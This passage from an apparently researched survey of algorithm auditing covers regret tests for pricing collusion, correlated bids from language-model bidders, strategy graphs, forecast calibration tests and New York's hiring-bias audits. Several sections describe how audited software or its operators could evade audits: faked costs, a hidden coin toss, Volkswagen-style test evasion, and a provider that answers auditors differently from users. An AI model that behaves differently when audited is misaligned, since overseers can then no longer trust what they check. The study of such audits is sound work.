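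| Prices | Lowest probability | Rounds needed | Time at one round per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 5.1 million | 59 days |
| 3 | 1% | 432 million | 14 years |
| 10 | 1% | 6.8 billion | 214 years |

These numbers of rounds are sufficient, but fewer might be enough. The proof allows for demand that changes arbitrarily from round to round, even to the seller's disadvantage, and for errors in all k² replacements at once. Hartline and colleagues list finding a better bound as an open problem and suggest the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent sales. A hotel that changes its prices once a day could not pass the audit in any reasonable time.

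### When the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs

The third step of the test resolves uncertainty about the seller's costs in the seller's favour. To measure how much this matters, Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, each choosing from 19 prices over a million rounds. In most of 100 runs, the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The higher prices raised the first seller's profit from 0.159 to 0.169 per round and the second's from 0.114 to 0.122.

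The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With an example threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor knows its cost but passes if the auditor considers 0.3 plausible. The result depends on cost because a seller with higher costs maximises its profit by charging more. When the rival charges 0.65, the most profitable price is about 0.52 for a seller with a cost of 0.1 and 0.60 for one with a cost of about 0.26. The log of a colluding low-cost seller can therefore look just like that of a competitive high-cost one.

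The simulation compares the estimates directly with the threshold, without the error margin. The software chose at random in only 1% of rounds, so it chose most prices with a probability of about 0.0005. The formula then gives a margin of about 150 after a million rounds, although no seller can earn as much as 1 per round. With this margin included, every seller would fail the test, including the competitive ones. The simulation is best read as showing how uncertain costs would affect an audit with ample data.

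A threshold of 0.05 is also too loose for this market. The first seller raised its price by a fifth but had a regret of only 0.012, so with enough data it would pass at that threshold even if the auditor knew its true cost. Catching it reliably would take a threshold of about 0.006, which requires about 70 times as many rounds.

Hartline and colleagues reply by drawing on a distinction in American competition law. Some conduct is illegal "per se", regardless of its effects. For other conduct, courts apply a "rule of reason" and examine the particular market. Failing the audit could be a violation per se, while a case-by-case inquiry into the seller's business would establish which costs are plausible. If an inquiry narrowed the range of plausible costs to between 0.05 and 0.15, the simulated seller would no longer pass. Regulators could also require companies that supply pricing software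 to log the costs that sellers enter. This would help with software that colludes even when given the true cost, as in the simulation, but not with sellers who enter a false one.

The inquiry makes the audit more reliable but less simple, because the regulator must also investigate each seller's finances. Hartline, Long and Zhang argued in 2024 that sellers could already pretend to have higher costs before they used algorithms, so the audit only needed to reduce the problem of algorithmic collusion to that existing one. This is a fair defence of the audit as an addition to existing law, but it means that a pass is weak evidence of competition wherever costs are hard to verify.

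A seller can also fail the test without colluding, because software that is bad at choosing prices will have high regret. Hartline and colleagues answer that good algorithms are easy to obtain, so a profit-seeking firm has no reasonable purpose in using a bad one. In the 2026 review, Hartline describes the requirement as competitive behaviour, not the absence of collusion. By that definition, a seller fails if it charges too much, whether out of ignorance or by design.

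The simulated sellers may also be less common in practice than in research papers. They used a form of Q-learning without memory, so they could not have learned to punish a rival's price cuts. Their prices stayed high because of errors in their estimates. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) simulated two sellers who didn't always change their prices at the same moment. Collusion between algorithms without memory disappeared when the sellers updated their prices independently, but persisted when the algorithms could see and respond to each other's current prices.

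### A verdict on the run

Suppose a seller secretly tosses a coin before it starts trading. It will run a collusive algorithm forever if the coin lands heads, and a competitive one forever if it lands tails. The coin lands tails, so the log shows only competitive prices.

Hartline and colleagues would pass this seller, even if the auditor had evidence of the coin toss. Their audit estimates the regret of the prices in the log, so the result depends on what the seller did, not on what its software might have done. They consider this appropriate both legally and technically.

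They prove that no calculation on a log can reliably estimate the regret of the algorithm that produced it. The algorithm here is the seller's whole procedure, including the coin toss that chooses between the collusive and competitive branches. Its expected regret lies between those of the two branches. But each log comes from only one branch, so any estimate that is accurate for both branches must be wrong for the algorithm as a whole. A longer log doesn't help, because the seller tosses the coin only once. The result holds even if the software gives every price some chance of being chosen in every round.

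A log with high regret is also evidence against only that run, since other runs of the same algorithm might have been competitive. Runs can differ even without a hidden coin toss, because early chance results can lead identical software to learn different rules, as in the earlier ε-greedy example. To judge the algorithm itself, an auditor needs many independent runs or access to the software.

For price regulation, it may be enough to judge the logged run, because buyers paid the prices set in that run. This gives no assurance about next year's prices, so Hartline, Long and Zhang want sellers to keep passing the test. Their test uses a fixed number of rounds, and they leave open how to make it continuous.

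### Coordination that only a comparison of bidders reveals

All of these calculations use one seller's log at a time. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that some coordination leaves no trace in individual logs in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid.

Suppose two bidders each bid amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. If their bids are independent, the highest bid averages 2/3. If their bids always match, it averages 1/2, and the seller loses a quarter of the revenue. Each bidder's own bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both cases, so the records differ only in how the two bidders' bids are correlated.

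A test that uses only one bidder's record will therefore flag coordinated bidders as often as honest ones. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders, it will also flag 5% of coordinated ones, however long the record is. Bidders need not have agreed to coordinate, since two firms that use the same language model may make similar bids without knowing that they share it.

Regret audits have a related weakness. A coordinated bidder could usually earn more by adjusting to what it shares with the other bidder, so its calibrated regret is above zero. But honest bidders also have some regret if their bids contain random variation that doesn't serve their interests. In one of Xu and colleagues' calculations, a bidder could gain 0.019 per round by changing its bids when the bidders were independent, but only 0.005 when they were almost perfectly coordinated, so a threshold loose enough to pass the honest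 bidders would also pass the coordinated ones. This argument is less secure than the one about single records because it assumes that the unexplained variation in honest bids is noise and not a sensible response to private information. Xu and colleagues also checked the comparison of regrets by simulation but did not prove it in general.

The obvious remedy is to test bidders in pairs. The auditor removes the part of each bid that public information explains, then checks whether the remainders are correlated. This worked well in simulations with independent honest bidders. With 20,000 auctions, the test had a 50% chance of detecting a correlation as small as about 0.02.

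To see whether real language models produce such correlations, Xu and colleagues had 20 models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, each under three different prompts. After controlling for everything the models could see about each order, they found an average correlation of 0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) between two copies of the same model at a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Different models had a correlation of almost exactly zero.

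The effect was small and inconsistent. The average ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 between developers, and the interval included zero at the other four temperatures. The correlation tended to fall as the temperature rose, which suggests that randomness in the models' answers weakens it. The experiment is reasonable evidence that shared models can produce correlated bids, but weak evidence about how much money this would cost anyone.

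Collusion is harder to detect in real markets because honest bidders are correlated too. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days of auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain network where specialist firms bid for the right to assemble each new block of transactions. After removing pairs known to belong to the same operator, they found that a pairwise test would need a cut-off of 0.81 to flag only 5% of the remaining pairs. Removing pairs that bid at similar times lowered the cut-off to 0.50, but some of the removed pairs may have been real competitors.

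More data would not lower these figures, because the correlations are real and not sampling errors. A correlation of 0.05, like the one between copies of a language model, would be invisible in such a market. Xu and colleagues estimate that five bidders coordinating at the lower cut-off could take 4.6% of the sellers' revenue without standing out. (The two halves of the study concern different bidders, since the firms on Ethereum don't use language models to bid.)

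They suggest that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of trying to detect conspiracies. On one day of the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to about 23 operators. The Herfindahl index, which measures market concentration by summing the squares of market shares, was 0.07 by identity and 0.23 by operator. A regulator can act on the operator figure without proving that anyone coordinated, but the figure doesn't show whether anyone did.

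### Querying frozen pricing policies

Logs can also miss the threats that sustain high prices. If two sellers keep their prices high because each would punish a price cut, and neither ever cuts its price, the log contains no punishment. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose testing a frozen copy of each seller's pricing policy, one that has stopped learning. The auditor records the price each copy would charge after every possible pair of previous prices.

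The answers form a strategy graph, in which each point is a pair of prices and an arrow leads from it to the pair that the two policies would charge next. With three possible prices, there are nine points. In a simple competitive case, all nine lead straight to the pair where both sellers charge the low price, and the sellers stay there. In a typical collusive case, the sellers stay at the high price, but seven of the nine points lead first to the low pair, which serves as a punishment, and then back to the high pair.

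Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure this pattern in several ways, and two worked best. The first, maximum betweenness, is the largest number of points whose route to the final prices passes through any one intermediate point, counting that point itself. It is 1 in the competitive case and 8 in the collusive one. The second is the number of arrows that lead directly to the final prices, which is 9 in the competitive case and 2 in the collusive one. Neither measure requires knowing demand, costs or even which prices are high.

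The researchers tested the measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning policies with 15 prices each, so each graph had 225 points. They compared the results with a collusion index that is 0 for competitive profits and 1 for monopoly profits. The index had a correlation of 0.67 with betweenness and −0.67 with the number of direct arrows. Both correlations kept the same sign when the researchers used a second learning algorithm and when they paired policies that had not learned together. The relationship was absent among sellers who put little weight on future profits, but hardly any of those sellers colluded.

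A correlation of 0.67 is enough to help a regulator choose which sellers to investigate, but not to decide a case. Eschenbaum and Meylahn say their screen "is not a finding of collusion" and offer no cut-off. A bottleneck in the graph may reflect a practical constraint, or an arbitrary response to prices the software rarely encountered while learning. The measures also miss sellers who would punish a price cut by competing forever, because there is then no route back to high prices. Of the 28 equilibria in the three-price game that looked competitive, 27 were of this kind, although learned policies rarely were of this kind.

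The method suits a small, fixed policy. Two sellers who each choose from 15 prices and remember one round have 225 possible situations, but three sellers who remember two rounds have over 11 million. If a policy randomises, each situation has several possible successors, and the measures no longer apply as defined. If it keeps learning, the frozen copy soon goes out of date. The auditor also has to confirm that the copy matches the software the seller uses, the same problem emissions testers had with Volkswagen's cars.

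## Testing probability forecasts against outcomes

Many decision rules depend on a stated probability. The clinic's staff phone patients with a high predicted risk of missing an appointment, and a bank may refuse applicants whose predicted risk of default exceeds 10%. An auditor of such a rule also has to check the probabilities, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether they are right. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may still have been right.

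Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that it rains on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast. Formally, if p is the forecast and y is 1 when it rains and 0 otherwise, E[y | p] = p. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure departures from this over t days with a score:

C = Σ (n(p)/t) × (ρ(p) − p)²

The sum covers every forecast p that the forecaster used. Here n(p) is the number of days with that forecast, and ρ(p) is the share of those days on which it rained. Ten days might look like this:

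| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Rain | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

It rained on one of the five 20% days, which matches the forecast, and on four of the five 60% days, or 80%. The score is 0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Ten days are too few to judge the forecasts, because even if the 60% forecasts were correct, it would rain on at least four of the five days about a third of the time.

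### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose that dry and rainy days alternate, and compare three forecasters:

| Forecast on dry days | Forecast on rainy days | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half the days, but misses the pattern. The third forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful.

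The Brier score, the average of (p − y)², separates them, and Foster and Hart (2023) use it to compare the first two forecasters. But an auditor can't easily set a pass mark for it, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the weather is. If a fair coin decided each day's weather, nobody could expect a score below 0.25. Foster and Vohra make the same point about a similar score and conclude that such scores are good for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one.

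The auditor could instead check calibration separately on the days that follow rain. The constant 50% forecast would fail, because in this climate it never rains two days running. But if two dry days always alternated with two rainy ones, the constant forecast would pass that check, and the auditor would have to look back two days to detect the failure.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

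For any forecaster who doesn't randomise, some sequence of weather gives a bad calibration score. In that sequence, it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomises can bring the score as close to zero as desired for any sequence of weather, even without knowing anything about the weather, as long as the weather doesn't depend on the forecaster's latest random draw.

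Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result beyond calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of days and passes the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, whatever process generates the weather. For every such test, some random way of forecasting will also pass 95% of the time, on every possible sequence of weather.

With a one-day test this is easy to see. If the true chance of rain is 50%, a forecaster who gives that figure must pass at least 95% of the time, so the test has to pass a 50% forecast whether or not it rains. Anyone can forecast 50%. Over 20 days there are about a million possible sequences, and the test can fail a constant 50% forecast on up to 5% of them, such as those that alternate. An ignorant forecaster then needs a better strategy. The proof that one exists goes as follows:

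1. Treat the test as a game. One player, whom researchers call Nature, chooses a process that generates the weather. The forecaster chooses a way of forecasting and wins by passing.
2. Suppose Nature chooses first and the forecaster learns the process, but not the weather it will produce. The forecaster can announce the true probabilities and pass at least 95% of the time.
3. Nature gains nothing by picking a process at random. For example, a coin toss between "rain every day" and "dry every day" is itself a process. Its true probability of rain is 50% on the first day, then 100% or 0%. A forecaster who knows how Nature randomises can still announce the true probabilities.
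4. By the minimax theorem, under some technical conditions, a player who can randomise does as well choosing first as choosing second, provided that one player's gain is the other's loss.
5. The forecaster can therefore choose a random strategy before learning anything about the process, and still pass 95% of the time (or as near to that as desired) against every process Nature could choose.

Step 4 needs a technical condition that holds because the number of days is fixed. Step 2 requires a test that passes the true probabilities for every process, and step 3 requires every mixture of processes to count as a process. The forecaster must also know the test, hide each random draw until the weather is settled, and have unlimited computing power. According to Foster and Vohra, keeping the test secret doesn't help the tester, because a secret test amounts to a random choice among known tests,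 which is a test of the same kind.

Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) point out in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* that such theorems prove a winning strategy exists without showing how to construct it. The theorems also don't make failing a test any less informative. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on political and economic pundits, some of whom gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time. A calibration test is good at catching such mistakes, but passing one is weak evidence of knowledge if the forecaster had a reason to game it.

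### Catching an ignorant forecaster

Step 3 of the proof no longer works if an informed forecaster takes the same test, because when Nature picks a process at random, the informed forecaster knows which one came up and the ignorant one doesn't. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the weather that occurred. Over ten alternating days, the constant 50% forecaster gave the observed sequence a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The forecaster who said 10% and 90% gave it 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is about 357 times as much. The test can identify the informed forecaster as reliably as desired within a fixed number of days, unless the other's forecasts are nearly always close to the truth.

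*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) compares two forecasters on the days when one gives a 40% chance of rain and the other gives 30%. It can't rain on both 40% and 30% of those days, so if such disagreements continue, at least one forecaster must fail. An informed forecaster passes whatever the other does, and an ignorant one fails for most processes, in a technical sense of "most". There may be no fixed limit on how long a failure takes to appear.

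Both tests require one of the forecasters to be informed. If neither is, the likelihood comparison still picks a winner. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter test that at most one of several ignorant forecasters can pass, except on a set of weather sequences that is small in a technical sense. However, the test also fails some informed forecasters, and ignorant ones can pass it by coordinating their random draws.

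An auditor with only one forecaster can restrict the theories that the forecaster may hold. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of rain is either 90% every day or 10% every day. The auditor can make the forecaster commit to one figure at the start, which an ignorant forecaster can only guess, and after a few weeks can tell from the weather whether it was right.

This fails if the auditor must also accept the theory that a coin toss decided between the two climates. Under that theory, the correct forecast is 50% on the first day, then 82% if it rained or 18% if it didn't, and so on. The test must pass these forecasts 95% of the time when the theory is true, and therefore at least 90% of the time in each climate. A forecaster who doesn't know which climate it is can use them and usually pass.

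Sandroni and Shmaya prove that an ignorant forecaster can still beat tests of fixed length in a wide class of cases where the permitted theories include all their mixtures. One such case is the set of processes in which reordering the wet and dry days doesn't change a sequence's probability. For that set, they construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can't beat, but it needs an infinite record. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, instead require the forecaster to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. Only an informed forecaster knows how long that will take.

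Pomatto (2021) identifies exactly which restrictions make it possible to tell an informed forecaster from an uninformed one. The best tests compare the forecaster's likelihoods with those of a hypothetical outside observer, so the auditor doesn't need a second forecaster. Under any restriction, however, an informed forecaster can fail when the truth lies outside the permitted set. This is a serious risk for the clinic, because its predictions change how many patients miss their appointments, and a list of simple, stable processes would leave out that effect.

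A test can also catch an ignorant forecaster if the forecaster's computing power is limited. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving very hard problems. In a factoring example from an earlier version of the paper (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006), the auditor reads wet and dry days as ones and zeros, which may happen to spell out a number followed by its prime factors, such as 15, 3, 5. The test fails a forecaster only if the correct factors appear after the forecaster gave them a probability below, say, 5%. Someone who knows the true probabilities will fail less than 5% of the time.

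An ignorant forecaster could pass on every sequence only by giving a probability of at least 5% to the correct factors of every number. Anyone could then factor a large number by drawing about 20 guesses from the forecasts, which would break widely used encryption. Real weather doesn't encode factors, so this result shows that computing limits matter in principle but doesn't provide a usable audit. Algorithms that need little computation can still achieve ordinary calibration on yes/no outcomes. Foster and Vohra offer more practical advice to be sceptical when a vastly complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

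### One patient's probability

Weather forecasters make many forecasts about similar days, but in other fields each forecast may concern a unique case. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) considers a program that predicts each patient's chance of surviving for five years. If the program knows only a patient's age and the shape of the tumour, an auditor can group similar patients and count the survivors. If it uses the patient's whole genome, every patient is unique, so the auditor has no group to count.

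Even if each patient has a true probability, we can't determine it from outcomes. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can distinguish the two groups. The records look exactly as they would if every patient had a 50% chance. A prediction of 50% is wrong for every patient, but nobody could show this from the data.

Dwork and colleagues therefore ask whether outcomes simulated from the predictions look like the real ones. An auditor's check A takes a patient i and an outcome, and returns 1 or 0. Write o* for the real outcome and õ for one drawn at random using the predicted probability. The predictor passes if, for every check A in an agreed collection:

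|Pr[A(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε

Suppose the clinic's software predicts that every patient has a 40% chance of missing an appointment. Half the patients are new, and 60% of them miss, compared with 20% of returning patients. A check that looks only at outcomes finds that 40% of appointments are missed in both the real and the simulated records. A check that returns 1 only for new patients who missed returns 1 on 30% of real records (0.5 × 0.6) but 20% of simulated ones (0.5 × 0.4). The difference of 0.1 exceeds an ε of 0.05, so the software fails.

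The requirement becomes stricter as the auditor gets more access:

| Access | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| None | Patients' files and outcomes |
| Sample | The same files, with the prediction for each patient |
| Query | Predictions for any patient the auditor invents as well |
| Code | The whole program |

If an auditor has no access to the predictions, the requirement is roughly that the average prediction be right in each of many groups of patients. If the auditor has sample access, meaning they can see the prediction for each sampled patient, the predictions must roughly be calibrated within each group, which researchers call multicalibration. Suppose every patient has a 40% risk of missing an appointment, but the software predicts 30% for half of them and 50% for the rest, depending on the first letter of their surname. The averages for new and returning patients both look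 right. An auditor who can see the predictions can select the patients given a 50% prediction and find that only 40% of them missed their appointments, even without suspecting that surnames matter.

Query access makes the requirement much harder to meet. An auditor can use the predictor's answers on easier cases to check its answers on harder ones, which allows tests that would otherwise take far too much computation. Dwork and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about which problems are computationally hard, that for some populations no efficient predictor can pass even quick checks of this kind. They see this as a scientific reason to give auditors at least query access, the same minimum that Cen and Alur defend on other grounds. The proof uses specially constructed populations, so it doesn't show how much query access would add to an audit of an ordinary risk score.

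The definition also assumes that patients are drawn independently from one population. If that population changes after the audit, a predictor that passed may no longer resemble it.

### Forecasts as a basis for decisions

The same calibration error can harm one user of a forecast and not another. In the ten-day table, it rained on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 50% loses nothing, because they would carry it at either 60% or 80%. An event organiser can move indoors at a cost of 0.7, or stay outdoors and lose 1 if it rains. Moving is worthwhile when the chance of rain exceeds 70%, so the organiser stays outdoors on the 60% days and loses 0.8 on average. Moving would have saved an average of 0.1 on those days, which make up half the table, or 0.05 per day over all ten days.

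That saving is the organiser's swap regret, called calibrated regret in the pricing audit. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who acts on them has any swap regret, whatever their options and payoffs. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) similarly connects decisions to simulated outcomes by requiring the average loss implied by the forecasts to match the actual average loss. On the 60% days, the organiser would expect to lose 0.6 but actually loses 0.8, so these forecasts fail that check too.

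Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, define calibration decision loss as the largest swap regret of any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A low value means that swap regret is low even for such users the auditor doesn't know about. If the auditor knows who the users are, a narrower requirement may be enough. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) gives one that limits swap regret for a specified set of users, though the limit is looser when users have more options.

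An auditor can't estimate calibration decision loss reliably from a log. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, to so many decimal places that none repeats. Each forecast appears in the log once, so its recorded frequency is either 0% or 100%. With hindsight, a user could have chosen the right action for every forecast, so the loss calculated from the log is at least 1/9, however long the log is. Bairaktari and colleagues conclude that no measure can both limit the regret of people who act on exact forecasts and approach zero as a perfectly calibrated forecaster's log grows.

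Their solution is to have users round the forecasts before acting on them. The new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, works as follows:

1. Round each forecast at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with chances that keep its average unchanged.
2. Estimate the largest regret from acting on the rounded forecasts, ignoring errors small enough for the rounding to have caused.
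3. Repeat this for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and take the larger of the estimated regret and 1/m each time. The smallest of these values is the score.

A user who rounds in the same way has a swap regret of at most four times the score. For example, if the score is 0.02, the user rounds to multiples of 1/64 and has a swap regret of at most 0.08. The error in estimating the score from T forecasts shrinks roughly as 1/√T, compared with 1/∛T for the best earlier measures with a comparable guarantee. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as much data instead of 1,000 times.

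These measures also change what the manipulation theorems mean for users. According to *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026), Hu and Wu's forecasting method keeps every user's total swap regret over T yes/no outcomes to roughly √T in the worst case, so the average per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can therefore produce numbers that people can safely treat as probabilities. Those numbers may not be much use, however. If rainy and dry days alternate, a constant 50% forecast causes no swap regret, but someone who relies on it to decide whether to carry an umbrella is right only half the time. To check that forecasts are informative, an auditor can compare their Brier score with that of a simple forecast, such as one based on the previous day's weather.

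## Auditing for bias with past decisions and with queries

A bank whose risk forecasts are perfectly calibrated may still refuse one group of applicants far more often than another. To find out whether it does, an auditor has to examine the software's decisions, either by counting past ones or by submitting new cases and observing the results.

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires the counting method for certain tools that screen or score candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

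### The impact ratio

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the measure these audits must report. For each group, the auditor divides the number of people the tool selected by the number who applied, then compares the result with the highest rate of any group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate

Suppose a tool selects 30 of 200 applicants from group 1 and 160 of 800 from group 2. The selection rates are 0.15 and 0.20, so group 1's impact ratio is 0.75. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

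With so few selections, chance could account for much of the difference. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/30 − 1/200 + 1/160 − 1/800), or about 0.18, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.52 to 1.07. The tool might select people from group 1 about half as often as people from group 2, or slightly more often than people from group 2. Ten times as many applicants with the same selection rates would narrow the interval to between 0.67 and 0.84. That would rule out equal rates but still not show whether the ratio is below 0.8.

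The interval concerns how the tool treats applicants like these. As a description of what happened to these 1,000 people, 0.75 is exact.

A fixed cut-off of 0.8 also produces false alarms. If the tool selected 20% of both groups in the long run, one group's ratio would still fall below 0.8 in about one in six audits of this size. Comparing more groups makes a false alarm more likely.

The city's rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant", but Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify which hypothesis the auditor should test. Suppose the law required a ratio of at least 0.8. The interval includes values above 0.8 and values well below it, so an auditor who presumed that the tool complied would pass it, while one who presumed that it didn't would fail it.

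The choice also affects how much data employers supply. An employer is safest supplying as little as possible if auditors presume compliance, but has a reason to supply plenty if they presume a breach, as in the pricing audit.

### Causes, qualifications and missing data

An impact ratio of 0.75 doesn't show why the rates differ. Suppose the tool screens for two jobs, and for each job it selects the same share of both groups:

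| Job | Share selected | Group 1 applicants | Selected | Group 2 applicants | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 10% | 150 | 15 | 400 | 40 |
| Assistant | 30% | 50 | 15 | 400 | 120 |
| Total | | 200 | 30 | 800 | 160 |

The impact ratio is 1 for each job but 0.75 overall, because a larger share of group 1 applied for the job that is harder to get. Pooling jobs can also hide a low ratio in one job when the ratio in another is high. Gerchick and colleagues list opaque pooling of data among the main faults of the published audits.

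The same example shows why the ratio is a poor guide to future applicants. If half of group 1 applied for each job next year, the overall ratio would rise to 1 without any change to the tool.

The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications. Equal selection rates may hide discrimination if one group is better qualified, and unequal rates may reflect a real difference in qualifications. Past decisions can't fully resolve this, because an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job (the selective-labels problem again).

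For tools that give scores, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1, but if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, all ten could be men.

Missing data can change the result too. Suppose the tool selects 36 of 200 known members of group 1 and 160 of 800 in group 2, for a ratio of 0.90. A further 200 applicants didn't state their group, and the tool selected 20 of them. If 100 of the 200 belong to each group, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.05. The city's rules don't let auditors infer people's sex or race from other information, so the calculation excludes these applicants. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that the audited tools could often breach the four-fifths rule if the missing applicants were taken into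 account.

### How employers have complied

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a dedicated job seeker might. They found 18 employers (5%) with audit reports, 13 (3%) with the notices that the law requires for applicants, and 11 with both. Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of work.

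The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer had to publish one.

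Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but this is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers have a reason to withhold bad results. The fine for breaking the city's law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a costlier discrimination case. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

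The reports also left out about 20% of the ratios, because auditors may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where the state's auditors found at least 17. Enforcement relies on complaints, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls went to the wrong place.

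### Choosing the inputs

An auditor who can query a tool can test it without waiting for the right applicants. For example, the auditor can submit an application from a woman, change only the sex, and submit it again. A log of past decisions would contain only one of the two results.

Le Merrer and colleagues describe a well-known example in which researchers tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The researchers assembled a set of photographs balanced by sex and skin tone, instead of relying on whatever mix customers had submitted. The programs did 8% to 21% worse on women than on men, and 12% to 19% worse on darker skin than on lighter.

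A query shows what the software would decide, but it still doesn't show what would happen next, such as whether message B would have brought patient 2 in.

The number of queries an audit needs depends on what the auditor wants to compare. Suppose a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, and the auditor draws realistic applications at random. A standard test then needs about 900 applications from each group, or 1,800 queries, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

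Testing with matched pairs requires far fewer cases. If the tool would select 20% of a set of applications when they are marked "male" and 15% when the same ones are marked "female", and no application is selected only when marked "female", about 160 pairs give the same chance of detection. Fewer are needed because everything except the sex field is held constant, but this also means the test can miss bias that works through other fields. A tool that ignores the sex field but scores applicants from women's colleges lower would pass, although it would select fewer women.

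An auditor who knows something about the form of the rule can reduce the number of queries further by choosing each one based on earlier answers. Suppose a tool accepts everyone who scores above some cut-off on a test marked from 1 to 1,000, but the cut-off may differ between men and women. The auditor asks about a man who scored 500, then one who scored 250 if the tool accepts the first or 750 if it rejects him, and keeps halving the range. Ten queries find the men's cut-off and ten more find the women's. If the auditor also knows how scores are distributed among the applicants in each group, they can then calculate both selection rates.

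Yan and Zhang studied this kind of selection in 2022 for auditors who know what type of model a provider uses. Cen and Alur say more generally that adaptive queries increase an audit's power at any given rate of false alarms. Adaptive selection saves fewer queries as the possible models become more flexible. If a model could give any combination of answers, the auditor could not use its past answers to predict the rest, and choosing queries at random would work just as well.

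Le Merrer and colleagues, whose examples come mainly from French law, say that a breach found with real data is easier to prosecute than a general conclusion drawn from invented cases. But real CVs contain personal data, and a judge may reject evidence from CVs the auditor had no right to use. Auditors can also face legal action if neither the law nor the company has given them permission.

### When the auditor gets different answers from users

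Cen and Alur say that results from black-box audits are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. This guarantee holds only if the provider gives the auditor the same answers it gives everyone else. Cen and Alur list manipulation as a problem for future work.

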